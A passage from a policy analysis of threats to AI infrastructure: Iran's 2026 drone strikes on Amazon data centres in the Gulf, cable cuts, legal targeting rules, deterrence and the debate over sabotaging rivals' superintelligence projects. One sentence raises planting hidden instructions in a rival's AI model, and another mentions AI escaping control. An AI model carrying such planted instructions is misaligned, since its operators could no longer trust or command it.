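None of the documented cases passes all four tests as a conflict over AI infrastructure. Such a conflict is quite possible, though, because the weapons used in the Houthi attack could have hit a data centre in the same city.

### Why a rival might still prefer a proxy

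A direct strike is more likely to work than a proxy attack, but the victim is also more likely to know whom to punish. Suppose that destroying a data centre is worth 10 to the attacker, and that retaliation would cost it 8. A direct strike works nine times in ten and always brings retaliation, so it is worth 9 − 8 = 1. A proxy attack works four times in ten, and the victim traces it to the sponsor with probability *a*. It is worth

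4 − 8*a*

which is better than the direct strike as long as *a* is below 3/8, or about 38 per cent. The numbers are invented and leave out the proxy's pay, but they show why a sponsor cares so much about deniability. With nuclear powers the cost of retaliation could be far more than 8, which is the main reason Jenne and Siroky give for rivals moving their conflicts to third countries.

An export ban is safer than either kind of attack, but it works only against a country that buys from the state imposing it. If China stopped selling gallium or rare earths to the United States, Chinese exporters would lose sales immediately, but the shortage would take months to affect data centres. A ban also has little effect on chips already running. A proxy can attack a specific site at a specific time, and a state can sponsor a proxy even if it sells nothing to the target country.

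Russia and Iran supply very little of the AI stack, so they have few exports to withhold and more reason to use proxies. RAND's *Proxy Warfare in Strategic Competition* finds that states often start sponsoring proxies because they feel acutely vulnerable, while concern for trade and investment tends to hold them back. China has more trade and investment to lose. The cases fit this pattern, since Russia and Iran have supported people who carried out violent attacks, while the Chinese operations against data centres consisted of comments and cartoons about electricity bills.

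However, proxies are poor bargaining tools. To win a concession, a sponsor has to convince its rival that conceding will end the attacks. Salehyan points out that a sponsor can't promise this if it doesn't control the proxy, and can't easily promise it while denying that it has one. A government that wanted Washington to relax its chip controls would do better to threaten an export ban, which it could lift the next day. Proxies are more useful to a state that only wants to reduce or delay its rival's compute.

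### How AI infrastructure differs from oil fields and governments

In the Cold War, sponsors usually wanted their proxies to take or keep control of a government. In Angola, where the Soviet Union and the United States backed opposite sides, the winner got the ministries, the army and the oil revenue. A new government could also change its country's AI supplier, but the AI infrastructure it took over would be a less valuable prize. A pro-Chinese faction that took power in a Gulf state would inherit data centres full of American chips it could not replace, and the American companies that run the software could lock it out within hours.

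A rebel group can also sell what an oil field or a mine produces. It can't do much with a captured data centre, which needs a lot of electricity, a network connection, specialist staff and passwords. The group could strip out the chips and sell them, but only once. A militia that attacks data centres would therefore still need its sponsor's money, so the sponsor should find it easier to control than the M23, which can tax mines.

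Data centres also differ from oil fields in who owns them. An oil field usually belongs to the host state, so an attack on it mainly harms that state. Many data centres abroad belong to a few American companies, so a militia can harm American interests without attacking an American base. But those companies can often limit the harm by moving work to another region. An attack would do the most damage where work is hard to move, either because local law requires data to stay in the country or because a developer is training a model on thousands of chips in one place.

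Jenne and Siroky conjecture that great powers most often back opposite sides when their rivalry is intense and a state has security ties to both, but their evidence comes from wars over control of governments. If this holds for AI, it is most likely to happen in states that host one power's data centres while keeping close ties with the other, such as Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. Both have strong governments and no domestic rebel movement to support, so a sponsor would probably have to back attackers based in a neighbouring country or hire saboteurs. Congo, by contrast, has dozens of armed groups, and mining revenue can fund them. A proxy war of the Cold War kind would therefore be easier to start over the minerals used for AI than over data centres.

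## Attacks on data centres and undersea cables

Iran's own forces carried out the most destructive attack on data centres so far. After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, it fired drones and missiles at Gulf states that host American forces. Within days it had damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented deliberate targeting of commercial data centres in a military operation. Russia had already hit a data centre with a cruise missile in 2022, but that one belonged to the Ukrainian government.

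### Iran's strikes on Amazon

IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) reproduces AWS's updates from the time. On the afternoon of 1 March, local time, objects struck a data centre in one of the UAE region's three availability zones and started a fire, and the fire brigade cut the power. About 17 hours later a second zone lost power while the first was still down. On 3 March AWS confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its UAE facilities and that a drone strike near a Bahrain facility had damaged it. The strikes caused structural damage, power failures and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting.

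Customers across the UAE region had trouble with rented machines, file storage, databases and the control panel for managing them. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the outages affected banking and payments. Food-delivery apps also failed, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. AWS first expected recovery to take several hours, but after the second zone failed it raised its estimate to at least a day. On 30 April it said the UAE region still could not reliably support customers' applications.

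Bahrain fared worse. Iranian attacks damaged AWS facilities there again in March and April, according to the digital-rights group SMEX, and the disruption of a second zone in April took the whole region offline. On 15 September, 198 days after the first strike, AWS announced that it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) adds that AWS promised its Bahrain customers another update in early 2027. AWS's notice on the UAE, reproduced in full on StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard*, lists all three zones as affected, including the one that had kept working in March.

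Iran has claimed more strikes than anyone else has confirmed.

| Date in 2026 | Reported event | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 March | Drones damage two AWS sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain | AWS |
| Early April | Fire at an Amazon facility in Bahrain after an Iranian attack | Bahrain's interior ministry |
| 2 April | Strike on an Oracle data centre in Dubai | Iranian state media only |
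| July | Two strikes "destroy" AWS buildings in Bahrain | Iran's Revolutionary Guards only |

UNN's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain* quotes the ministry on the April fire. The only evidence for the July claims is statements from the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, reported in w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) and NDTV's *Iran claims it attacked Amazon data centre in Bahrain*. AWS's Bahrain region had been offline since April, so a strike there in July would have gained Iran little except publicity.

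Iranian state television said the Guards carried out the March attacks "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Guards also said they attacked Amazon because it supports the American military. Amazon does sell cloud services to the Pentagon, under a contract it shares with Microsoft, Google and Oracle, but nobody has published evidence that any military was using these three sites.

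The attack was not a proxy conflict, because that requires a state to act through a third party, and the Guards are Iranian forces who claimed the strikes as their own. It also doesn't fit the definition of a confrontation over AI well, because Iran supplies almost none of the world's AI and hit the data centres as part of a much wider war in which it also attacked American bases. Iran signed the WAICO agreement only on 31 July, and there is no public evidence that China helped choose the targets.

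Other armies have attacked data centres. American and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran on 5 March, according to *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026). On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit one run by Iran's state-owned Bank Sepah, according to a Georgia Tech account. By October lawyers were also discussing Russian and Ukrainian attacks on data centres, which are the subject of *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026).

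### Why the backups failed

Cloud companies design a region to survive the loss of one availability zone. AWS's file-storage service, S3, kept working normally after the first UAE zone lost power and began to fail only when the second lost power too.

Losing a second zone is much worse than losing the first, partly because of how databases prevent errors. Amazon's DynamoDB, for example, keeps three copies of each record in different zones and accepts a change only when at least two copies have stored it. With two zones down, the remaining copy cannot accept changes, even if its building is undamaged.

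The remaining zone also has too few machines to carry the full load. If each of the three zones normally runs at 60 per cent of capacity, two can carry the load at 90 per cent, but one would have to run at 180 per cent. In March customers could not start new machines anywhere in the UAE region, even in the zone that no drone had hit.

The design assumes that zones fail independently. If each zone has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, then the chance of losing at least two of the three is

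3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03 per cent

If the risk came instead from a 1 per cent chance of an attack on the whole region, with each zone having an even chance of being hit, each zone would be half as likely to fail as before. But an attack would disable two or more zones half the time, so the chance of losing at least two would be 0.5 per cent, about 17 times higher than before. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever a single cause can reach every site. Separate power supplies and buildings protect against fires and floods, but not against an enemy that knows where the sites are.

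Christian's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (2026) gives the same explanation for the Gulf failures. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), AWS said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services are designed to withstand.

A copy in another region would have survived, and by the second day AWS was advising customers to move elsewhere, ideally to Europe. Some customers may have had legal reasons not to keep a copy in another region. The UAE's central bank, for example, requires banks to hold their main records inside the country. Governments write such rules to stop foreigners from reading or withholding the data, but keeping the data in the country also leaves it exposed to the same drone attacks.

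### The threat to Stargate UAE

On 31 March Iranian state media announced that Iran would target American companies including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming a potential target, the Stargate UAE data-centre project in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building the $30 billion, one-gigawatt site with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners, as the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus. Because the UAE chose American AI suppliers over Chinese ones, the campus is closely associated with the United States, which makes it a more attractive target for America's enemies.

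The UAE has kept the project but is changing its design, according to six people cited in the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Officials had planned a single campus but now expect to spread most of the later phases across the country. They are also considering air defences, stronger concrete and underground halls. The first phase will go ahead with some added protection, and its first 200 megawatts were due to open in 2026. Reuters could not establish how much the changes would cost or how long they would delay the project. G42 said work was progressing as planned, which may be true of the first phase even if the later ones change.

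Investors have sounded confident in public. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) quotes a claim made at a forum in June that major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf, and AWS says it is replacing its damaged equipment in the UAE. But companies that have already spent billions in a country have good reason to stay and to sound calm. Where they build their next large sites will be better evidence of how confident they are.

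Insurance could affect those decisions, because ordinary property policies exclude war damage. Owners have to buy separate political-violence insurance to cover it, and insurers can raise the price or refuse to renew once fighting starts. If the premium were 1 per cent a year, insuring Stargate UAE would cost $300 million annually. Few insurers would want to carry so much risk at one site. Lenders usually require insurance, so a government that wants the campus built may have to agree to cover the losses itself.

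Iran's public claim of responsibility makes it easier for insurers to apply a war exclusion. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which Western governments blamed on Russia, insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck because they considered the attack an act of war. New Jersey courts sided with Merck in 2022 and 2023, reading the exclusion as covering only traditional military action. An insurer would have a much stronger case after a drone strike that an army announced on television. Cloud customers can't expect much compensation either, because AWS's standard contract excludes liability for failures caused by war.

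### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. It doesn't cover whether Iran was entitled to use force against the UAE, or whether an ally had to respond. The main treaty on which targets are lawful is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to it, but customary law binds them to the same basic rules.

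Under those rules an attacker may target only military objectives, and an object has to meet two conditions to be one:

- By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or disabling it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Whether a data centre meets the contribution condition usually depends on its current use or its purpose, meaning its intended future use. According to Just Security, a data centre that stores military intelligence or runs an army's AI clearly contributes, while one that holds park rangers' personnel files does not. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon isn't enough, because the particular building has to serve the military. A data centre also doesn't meet the condition just because an army once trained a model there, if the army now runs that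 model somewhere else.

On the prevailing view, an attacker who is unsure whether a building is a military target must treat it as civilian. Iran therefore could not lawfully bomb the AWS sites to find out what they were for. The sites probably did not store much American military data, because American rules require contractors to keep such data in the United States or on American bases unless an official approves an exception. The military is more likely to have used the sites to run AI close to the fighting, which would reduce delay. But this is a guess based on general practice, and there is no evidence about these particular buildings.

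The law requires an attacker to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, even when the target is a military objective. The attacker must also call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, a rule known as proportionality.

### Shared buildings and disputed rules

Most commercial data centres have thousands of customers. If an army rents 200 servers in a building with 10,000, a missile cannot destroy only those 200. Lawyers broadly agree that the whole building can become a military objective, but they disagree about how to count damage to the other 9,800 servers when weighing the civilian harm from an attack.

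| Who uses the building | View shared by the United States and Israel | View of the International Committee of the Red Cross |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians only | No attack | No attack |
| The military only | Attack allowed, subject to harm to people and nearby buildings | The same |
| Both, in a way that an attacker cannot separate | Attack allowed on the same terms, and civilian servers inside do not count | Civilian servers count as harm and may make the attack excessive |

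Under both views, an attacker must count harm to people in the building and foreseeable harm elsewhere. If patients would die because their hospital's software ran on the destroyed servers, the attacker must count those deaths. Inconvenience, such as being unable to check a bank balance, does not count. An attacker may struggle to predict these effects because cloud companies rarely reveal whose software runs in which building.

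Moffet and Travers take a stricter position than either view. They argue that an attack on a shared data centre risks being indiscriminate, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers, and they call the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. The argument about shared buildings is hard to reconcile with how armies treat bridges and power stations, which civilians also use but which can still be lawful targets. Their judgment on Iran is stronger, because it does not depend on that argument. If no military was using the AWS sites or about to use them, the strikes were unlawful on every view. Whether they were war crimes also depends on what Iranian commanders knew. Commanders who honestly but wrongly believed the sites were military may have broken the law without committing a war crime.

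The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* argues instead that lawyers should assess a data centre's building, servers and data as separate objects. In theory, this would protect a landlord's building from becoming a target just because of one tenant's files. In practice, a drone attack would hit all three together, so the approach matters more for cyberattacks, which can disable some servers and leave others running.

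Lawyers have also not settled whether data is an "object" in the legal sense. If it is, the loss of customer records at AWS in Bahrain counts as civilian damage in its own right. If not, only the ruined machines count, even though most customers cared far more about the records.

UNIDIR holds that an attacker should ignore backups held elsewhere when assessing the advantage of destroying a data centre. Just Security agrees that a data centre with backups can still be a military objective, but says that the attacker gains less by destroying it, so less civilian harm is acceptable. On that view, an army that keeps good backups gives some legal protection to the civilians who share its data centre.

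Data centres can also draw other countries into a war, because an army can rent servers almost anywhere. Israel's military reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off the unit involved in 2025. An enemy of Israel could have argued that the Dutch data centre was contributing to Israeli operations. Attacking it would have meant attacking a NATO member, which is one reason UNIDIR worries about wars spreading this way.

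### Undersea cables

Repair ships fix roughly 150 to 200 undersea cable faults a year worldwide, most of them caused by fishing gear and ships' anchors. A break near Russia or China is therefore weak evidence of sabotage, and investigators have to find out what the crew of the ship involved knew and intended.

The best-known prosecution over cable damage in the Baltic concerns the *Eagle S*, a tanker carrying Russian oil products. On 25 December 2024 it dragged its anchor along the bed of the Gulf of Finland, damaging a power cable between Finland and Estonia and four telecommunications cables. Finnish police boarded the ship, and prosecutors charged the captain and two officers, who blamed faulty equipment. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case, finding that the prosecutors had not proved intent. It ruled that any negligence was a matter for the officers' home countries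 or for the Cook Islands, where the ship was registered, because the damage had happened outside Finnish territorial waters. The prosecutors appealed. The cable owners put their losses at €60 million or more, but telecoms companies rerouted their traffic and most users noticed nothing.

Swedish prosecutors ruled out sabotage in the case of the *Vezhen*, a cargo ship that cut a cable between Sweden and Latvia in January 2025. They blamed the break on bad weather, defective equipment and poor seamanship.

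In February 2025 the *Hong Tai 58*, a ship registered in Togo with a Chinese crew, cut a cable between Taiwan and its Penghu islands. The cable's owner, Chunghwa Telecom, moved the traffic to other cables. The captain admitted carelessness but denied cutting the cable on purpose. In June a court in Tainan found that he had acted deliberately, since his charts marked the cables, and sentenced him to three years in prison. Prosecutors did not prove that anyone in China had ordered him to do it.

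Internet traffic can be rerouted only if there is a spare route. In February 2023 two Chinese vessels cut both cables to Taiwan's Matsu islands within a week, and about 14,000 people had very slow internet for some 50 days. Taiwan's government did not accuse the crews of acting deliberately. A ministry on such an island would have lost almost all access to a closed American model, but it would have kept an open-weight model running on its own machines.

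Fighting in the Red Sea has damaged cables indirectly. In February 2024, a Houthi missile attack damaged the cargo ship *Rubymar*, and its crew abandoned it. American officials concluded that the drifting ship's anchor had probably cut three cables. Nobody has shown that the Houthis meant to damage the cables. One telecoms company estimated that the cuts affected a quarter of the data traffic between Asia and Europe.

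More cables failed near Jeddah in September 2025, and the cable industry's protection committee thought a commercial ship's anchor was the likely cause. This case is the most relevant to AI because Microsoft reported how the failures affected Azure, its cloud service, which hosts many AI applications. Some traffic through the Middle East slowed, but Microsoft rerouted it without losing service.

Cable cuts would probably affect AI traffic less than most other kinds, though operators don't publish separate figures for it. A 1,000-word chatbot answer is about 6 kilobytes, while an hour of high-definition film is about 3 gigabytes, as much as half a million such answers. Rerouting data around a cut might add a tenth of a second to a reply that takes several seconds to write. Training usually happens inside one data centre or a few close together, so a broken cable in the Red Sea does not stop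 it.

Service has recovered better after cable damage than it did in the AWS regions, because cables store no data. Once traffic takes another route, the loss of a cable slows customers' connections only a little.

### What protection costs

Copying data to another region is the cheapest protection, and it worked in the Gulf. AWS says that most of its customers there resumed operations elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data that they could still reach. Storing a second copy of 100 terabytes would cost a company about $27,600 a year at AWS's usual American list price of about $23 per terabyte per month. Recovering from a stored copy can take hours or days, so a company that can't wait needs a second system already running, which nearly doubles its bill.

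AI chips are harder to back up. A state that loses a gigawatt of them has to replace them, and it may have to compete with every other buyer to do so. Dispersal, which the UAE is now planning, limits how much a single attack can destroy. If the UAE built five equal sites instead of one campus, it would lose a fifth of its capacity if one were destroyed, but it would have to pay for five grid connections, five cooling systems and five sets of guards.

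Spreading computing across several sites would protect a government's everyday AI services better than it would protect a frontier training run. Running a finished model is easy to divide between sites because each request needs only a few machines. Training is harder to divide because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. Developers have trained models across several data centres, but they needed very fast links between them.

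A Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million, while an Iranian Shahed drone costs an estimated $20,000 to $50,000. Firing a Patriot would still make sense to save a building worth billions, and guns, jammers and small interceptors are much cheaper ways to stop slow drones. Scarcity is a bigger problem than cost, because an interceptor that guards a data centre isn't available to guard a city or a desalination plant. Air-defence batteries are also military objectives, so a government that uses one to guard a civilian data centre may place a lawful target near it.

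Governments can weaken the legal case for attacking commercial data centres by keeping their armed forces out of them. The law of armed conflict requires governments to take feasible steps to protect their own civilians from attack, and *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) points out that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the danger in wartime. South Korea built a separate centre for its military data, so when North Korea attacked that centre in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. An army that uses its own data centres has to buy its own chips, and may end up with older or fewer chips than it could rent. Israel has argued that commercial clouds give it capabilities that government data centres cannot. Separation also won't protect civilian data centres from an attacker that doesn't check or care what a building is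 for.

A data embassy protects a state's records by keeping them in a friendly country under the state's own legal control. Estonia opened the first one in Luxembourg after a 2017 agreement. As with an ordinary embassy, Luxembourg's authorities may not enter it without Estonia's permission. The Estonian government expected to pay only around €2 million over the first five years. Ukraine took a similar approach, changing its law a week before Russia's invasion in 2022 so that it could store government data abroad, then moving large amounts to foreign clouds.

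Data embassies are cheap because they mostly hold records. A state that also wanted to run its AI from one would have to buy or rent chips there at the same prices as anywhere else, and choose a host that is safer than home. A 2018 Bahraini law lets foreign customers keep data in Bahrain's data centres under their own countries' laws. Any customer that did this in AWS's Bahrain region and kept no other copy has lost the data.

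## Deterrence, sabotage and escalation between AI rivals

Backups and air defences limit the damage from an attack. Governments also try to prevent attacks by threatening to retaliate. A strong state often makes this threat on an ally's behalf, which is called extended deterrence. The United States, for example, has promised to help defend Japan. No government has yet had to decide in peacetime whether such a promise means going to war over a data centre owned by a company such as Amazon.

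### What defence treaties cover

Whether an American defence treaty covers an attack depends on where it happens, regardless of who owns the building. A missile strike on an American company's data centre in Frankfurt would be an attack on Germany, so the North Atlantic Treaty would apply. No American defence treaty would cover a strike on the same company's data centre in Abu Dhabi, even if it did more harm to American AI.

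| Host | American commitment | What it means for a data centre there |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | North Atlantic Treaty, 1949 | An armed attack counts as an attack on every member, and each chooses how to help |
| Japan | Security treaty, 1960 | The United States would act against an armed attack on any territory that Japan administers |
| Qatar | Executive order, October 2025 | An attack on Qatar's critical infrastructure counts as a threat to American security, but any president can revoke the order |
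| Bahrain | Security agreement, 2023 | The two governments would meet at once to decide on a response |
| United Arab Emirates | No mutual-defence treaty | Nothing automatic |

The Qatari order comes closest to a promise to protect data centres, because it explicitly covers critical infrastructure. China's only mutual-defence treaty is with North Korea, so a Chinese company's data centre in Laos would have no comparable protection.

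These treaties apply to an "armed attack", which certainly includes missiles and armed drones. Arson and hacking are harder to classify. NATO members declared in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger their treaty, and in 2016 they extended this to "hybrid" campaigns, which mix covert and open methods. The United States and Japan agreed in 2019 that a cyberattack could count as an armed attack under their treaty. Governments would decide each case at the time, so a careful saboteur could hope to avoid triggering a treaty.

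### What makes the promise believable

An attacker weighs what it would gain against what retaliation would cost. If the gain is *g*, the cost of retaliation is *c*, and the attacker thinks retaliation has a probability *p*, the promise deters it when

*pc* > *g*

If *c* is 100 and *g* is 10, an 11 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, thought that American retaliation had to be only 5 per cent credible to deter the Soviet Union but 95 per cent credible to reassure the Europeans. A host government may therefore worry about a promise of retaliation even while that promise is deterring attacks.

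Deniable attacks are harder to deter because retaliation is less likely. If the victim identifies the attacker one time in ten, and then retaliates half the time, the probability of retaliation, *p*, is only 5 per cent. A threat that deterred a state from launching a missile strike would not deter it from hiring an arsonist.

During the Cold War, the United States made its promises to defend allies more believable by stationing troops where an attack would kill them. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that the garrison in West Berlin could not have held the city, but the deaths of its soldiers would have made it very hard for a president to stay out of the war. Destroying servers would not create the same pressure, since their owner can replace them. An American data centre beside an American base would come closer, because an attack on it could also kill American troops.

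The United States has a mixed record of responding to attacks on its partners' infrastructure. After blaming Iran for the 2019 attack on the Abqaiq oil plant, it imposed sanctions and sent troops and air defences to Saudi Arabia, but did not bomb Iran. Iran's strikes on Amazon in March 2026 were not a fair test of deterrence, because the United States was already bombing Iran and could no longer deter it by threatening to start.

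The host and the guarantor also have different things to lose. An attack kills people in the host country, damages its power grid and may frighten investors away for years. The guarantor loses some compute and a company's equipment, worth $30 billion if the target is Stargate UAE. But if it retaliates against a nuclear power, it puts its own cities at risk. Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk New York to defend Paris, and it seems much less likely that one would risk it over a data center. The guarantor would retaliate mainly to keep the trust of its other allies. A host close to the attacker may want less retaliation than the guarantor does, because the next missile would probably hit the host's territory.

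Washington's promises would be easier to believe if they were limited, for example to sanctions or to giving the victim priority for new Nvidia chips. Replacing lost chips quickly would also reduce the attacker's gain, so a smaller chance of retaliation would deter it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known theory of deterrence between AI rivals is about the leading powers, not their allies. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental work. A rival that kept control of such a system could dominate everyone else, and losing control of it would put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore threaten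 to sabotage the project, and the threat would discourage the rival from seeking dominance.

The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because neither would survive the response. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates their forecast that states will behave this way from their recommendation that governments should make the standoff more stable because it is the safest option available.

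In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. They distinguish this from research in which AI only assists people. They think recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

MAIM works only if four things are true:

- Rivals can see how close a project is to superintelligence.
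- Sabotage can stop the project or delay it for a long time.
- The state running the project believes that its rivals will act.
- That state does not respond to sabotage with a war.

### What rivals can see

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a standoff based on sabotage would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had enough ability to disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja are confident that each side could see enough. They say that spying on rivals' technology is already the job of intelligence agencies and that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax.

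*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 guest article in AI Frontiers, argues that reliable observation is harder than this. Analysts can estimate a data centre's power use from satellite images, but the building looks much the same whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A better algorithm may leave no visible trace. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might misjudge the evidence it sees.

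David Abecassis, another critic, argues that recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years under most projections. They also argue that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposal at least includes inspections and other ways of checking. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a recommendation but a weaker defence of it as a forecast, because a state that can't see its rival's progress may strike too early or not at all.

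### What sabotage can achieve

Delaney lists possible actions in order of severity: cyberattacks on training runs, covert damage to data centres, assassinations of researchers, conventional missile strikes, and nuclear strikes or nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across a continent. The attacks would count as successful only if they delayed American AI development by at least six months.

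Hendrycks and Khoja think this is achievable. Frontier data centres are too big and produce too much heat to be easily hidden underground, and the supply chain for AI chips has weak points where a great power could block it for months or years. Sabotage could also work without destroying anything. Delaney suggests that American commanders might not dare to use an American model if China planted hidden instructions in it, or merely claimed to have done so.

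In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates objections he raised with two RAND colleagues, including that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The disagreement arises partly because the two sides assume different aims for an attack. Interrupting one training run might require reaching only a few buildings, but ending a country's AI programme would require attacking most of the supply chain repeatedly.

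Stuxnet, the best-known act of sabotage against a strategic technology programme, suggests that sabotaging a rival's AI programme might delay it only briefly. Around 2009 and 2010 the computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran soon replaced them and went on enriching uranium. A delay of a few months could be more valuable in AI, where it would equal most of the American lead, but only if the saboteur used the time well.

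Better security could increase the risk of escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, rivals could threaten them only with ballistic missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Delaney concludes that anyone who favours MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI companies. But weaker security would also make it easier for criminals and terrorists to steal the models.

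### Whether the threat would be believed

RAND's strongest objection is that a state threatened with sabotage may as well continue its AI project, because it would lose the project by giving in and lose roughly the same thing if its rival sabotaged it.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose success is worth 10 to the state, giving up is worth 0, and sabotage costs it 1 in wasted money and damaged equipment. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, the value of carrying on is

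10(1 − *s*) − *s* = 10 − 11*s*

The state should therefore carry on unless *s* is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. To deter it with sabotage that works only half the time, the rival would have to inflict a loss of more than 10, which is far worse than losing some servers. The rival would have to attack something else the state valued, and the dispute would no longer be only about AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even if it failed to deter. An undeterred state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less dangerous methods than recursion. If it ignored several smaller acts of sabotage, its rivals would learn how determined it was before they considered anything worse.

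Critics also say that MAIM has no clear red line for triggering sabotage. A nuclear launch is a distinct event, but a country can automate its research a little more each month without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion is a usable red line and that vague ones can work too. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. However, an attack that blacks out a country is obvious when it happens, while people outside a company may not be able to tell when it has automated 90 per cent of its research.

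### Whether retaliation would stay limited

Deterrence theorists generally expect the side with less at stake to back down. Delaney thinks this would probably be the United States, since American voters care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world, and China might agree to slow its own AI in return. But American leaders might think China was bluffing, or refuse to look weak.

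Wildeford warns in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the AI race could cause confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis within a decade, partly because the rules would be much less clear. For example, China built its intercontinental missiles to carry nuclear warheads. If it fired one with a conventional warhead at a data centre in Virginia, the United States would have about half an hour to guess whether the warhead was nuclear.

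Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side could retaliate after any attack, so neither had a reason to strike first, whereas MAIM depends on constant readiness to strike first. He and his colleagues expected a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is not built on retaliation and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They wrote in September 2025, after the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June and a ceasefire had followed within days. Five months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again, and Iranian drones were hitting data centres in the Gulf. Iran also lacked the nuclear weapons that China and the United States have, so the comparison is weak support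 for the idea that either country would accept such attacks quietly.

Delaney puts rough probabilities on the argument: 70 per cent that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, 60 per cent that it would then resort to effective sabotage, and 60 per cent that the United States would then back down. Multiplying them gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 per cent

for the chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. These are one researcher's guesses. They are useful mainly because they show how a theory can look plausible at each step and still be more likely to fail than to work.

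Sabotage could become common even if it deterred nobody. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. If neither state sabotages the other, each gets 3. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. If both do, each gets 1. Each state gets more by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

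Root's model also includes risks that would hurt both states, such as AI that escapes control, and these could make cooperation possible. Suppose winning alone is worth only 2, because a hurried winner might lose control of its own system. Each state would then prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, since mutual restraint is worth 3. But if it expected sabotage, it would still sabotage in return.

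### Resilience as an alternative

Mazarr would replace threats with what he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would also watch each other closely, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and protect their infrastructure so that no first strike could succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also prioritises resilience over winning the race or slowing it down.

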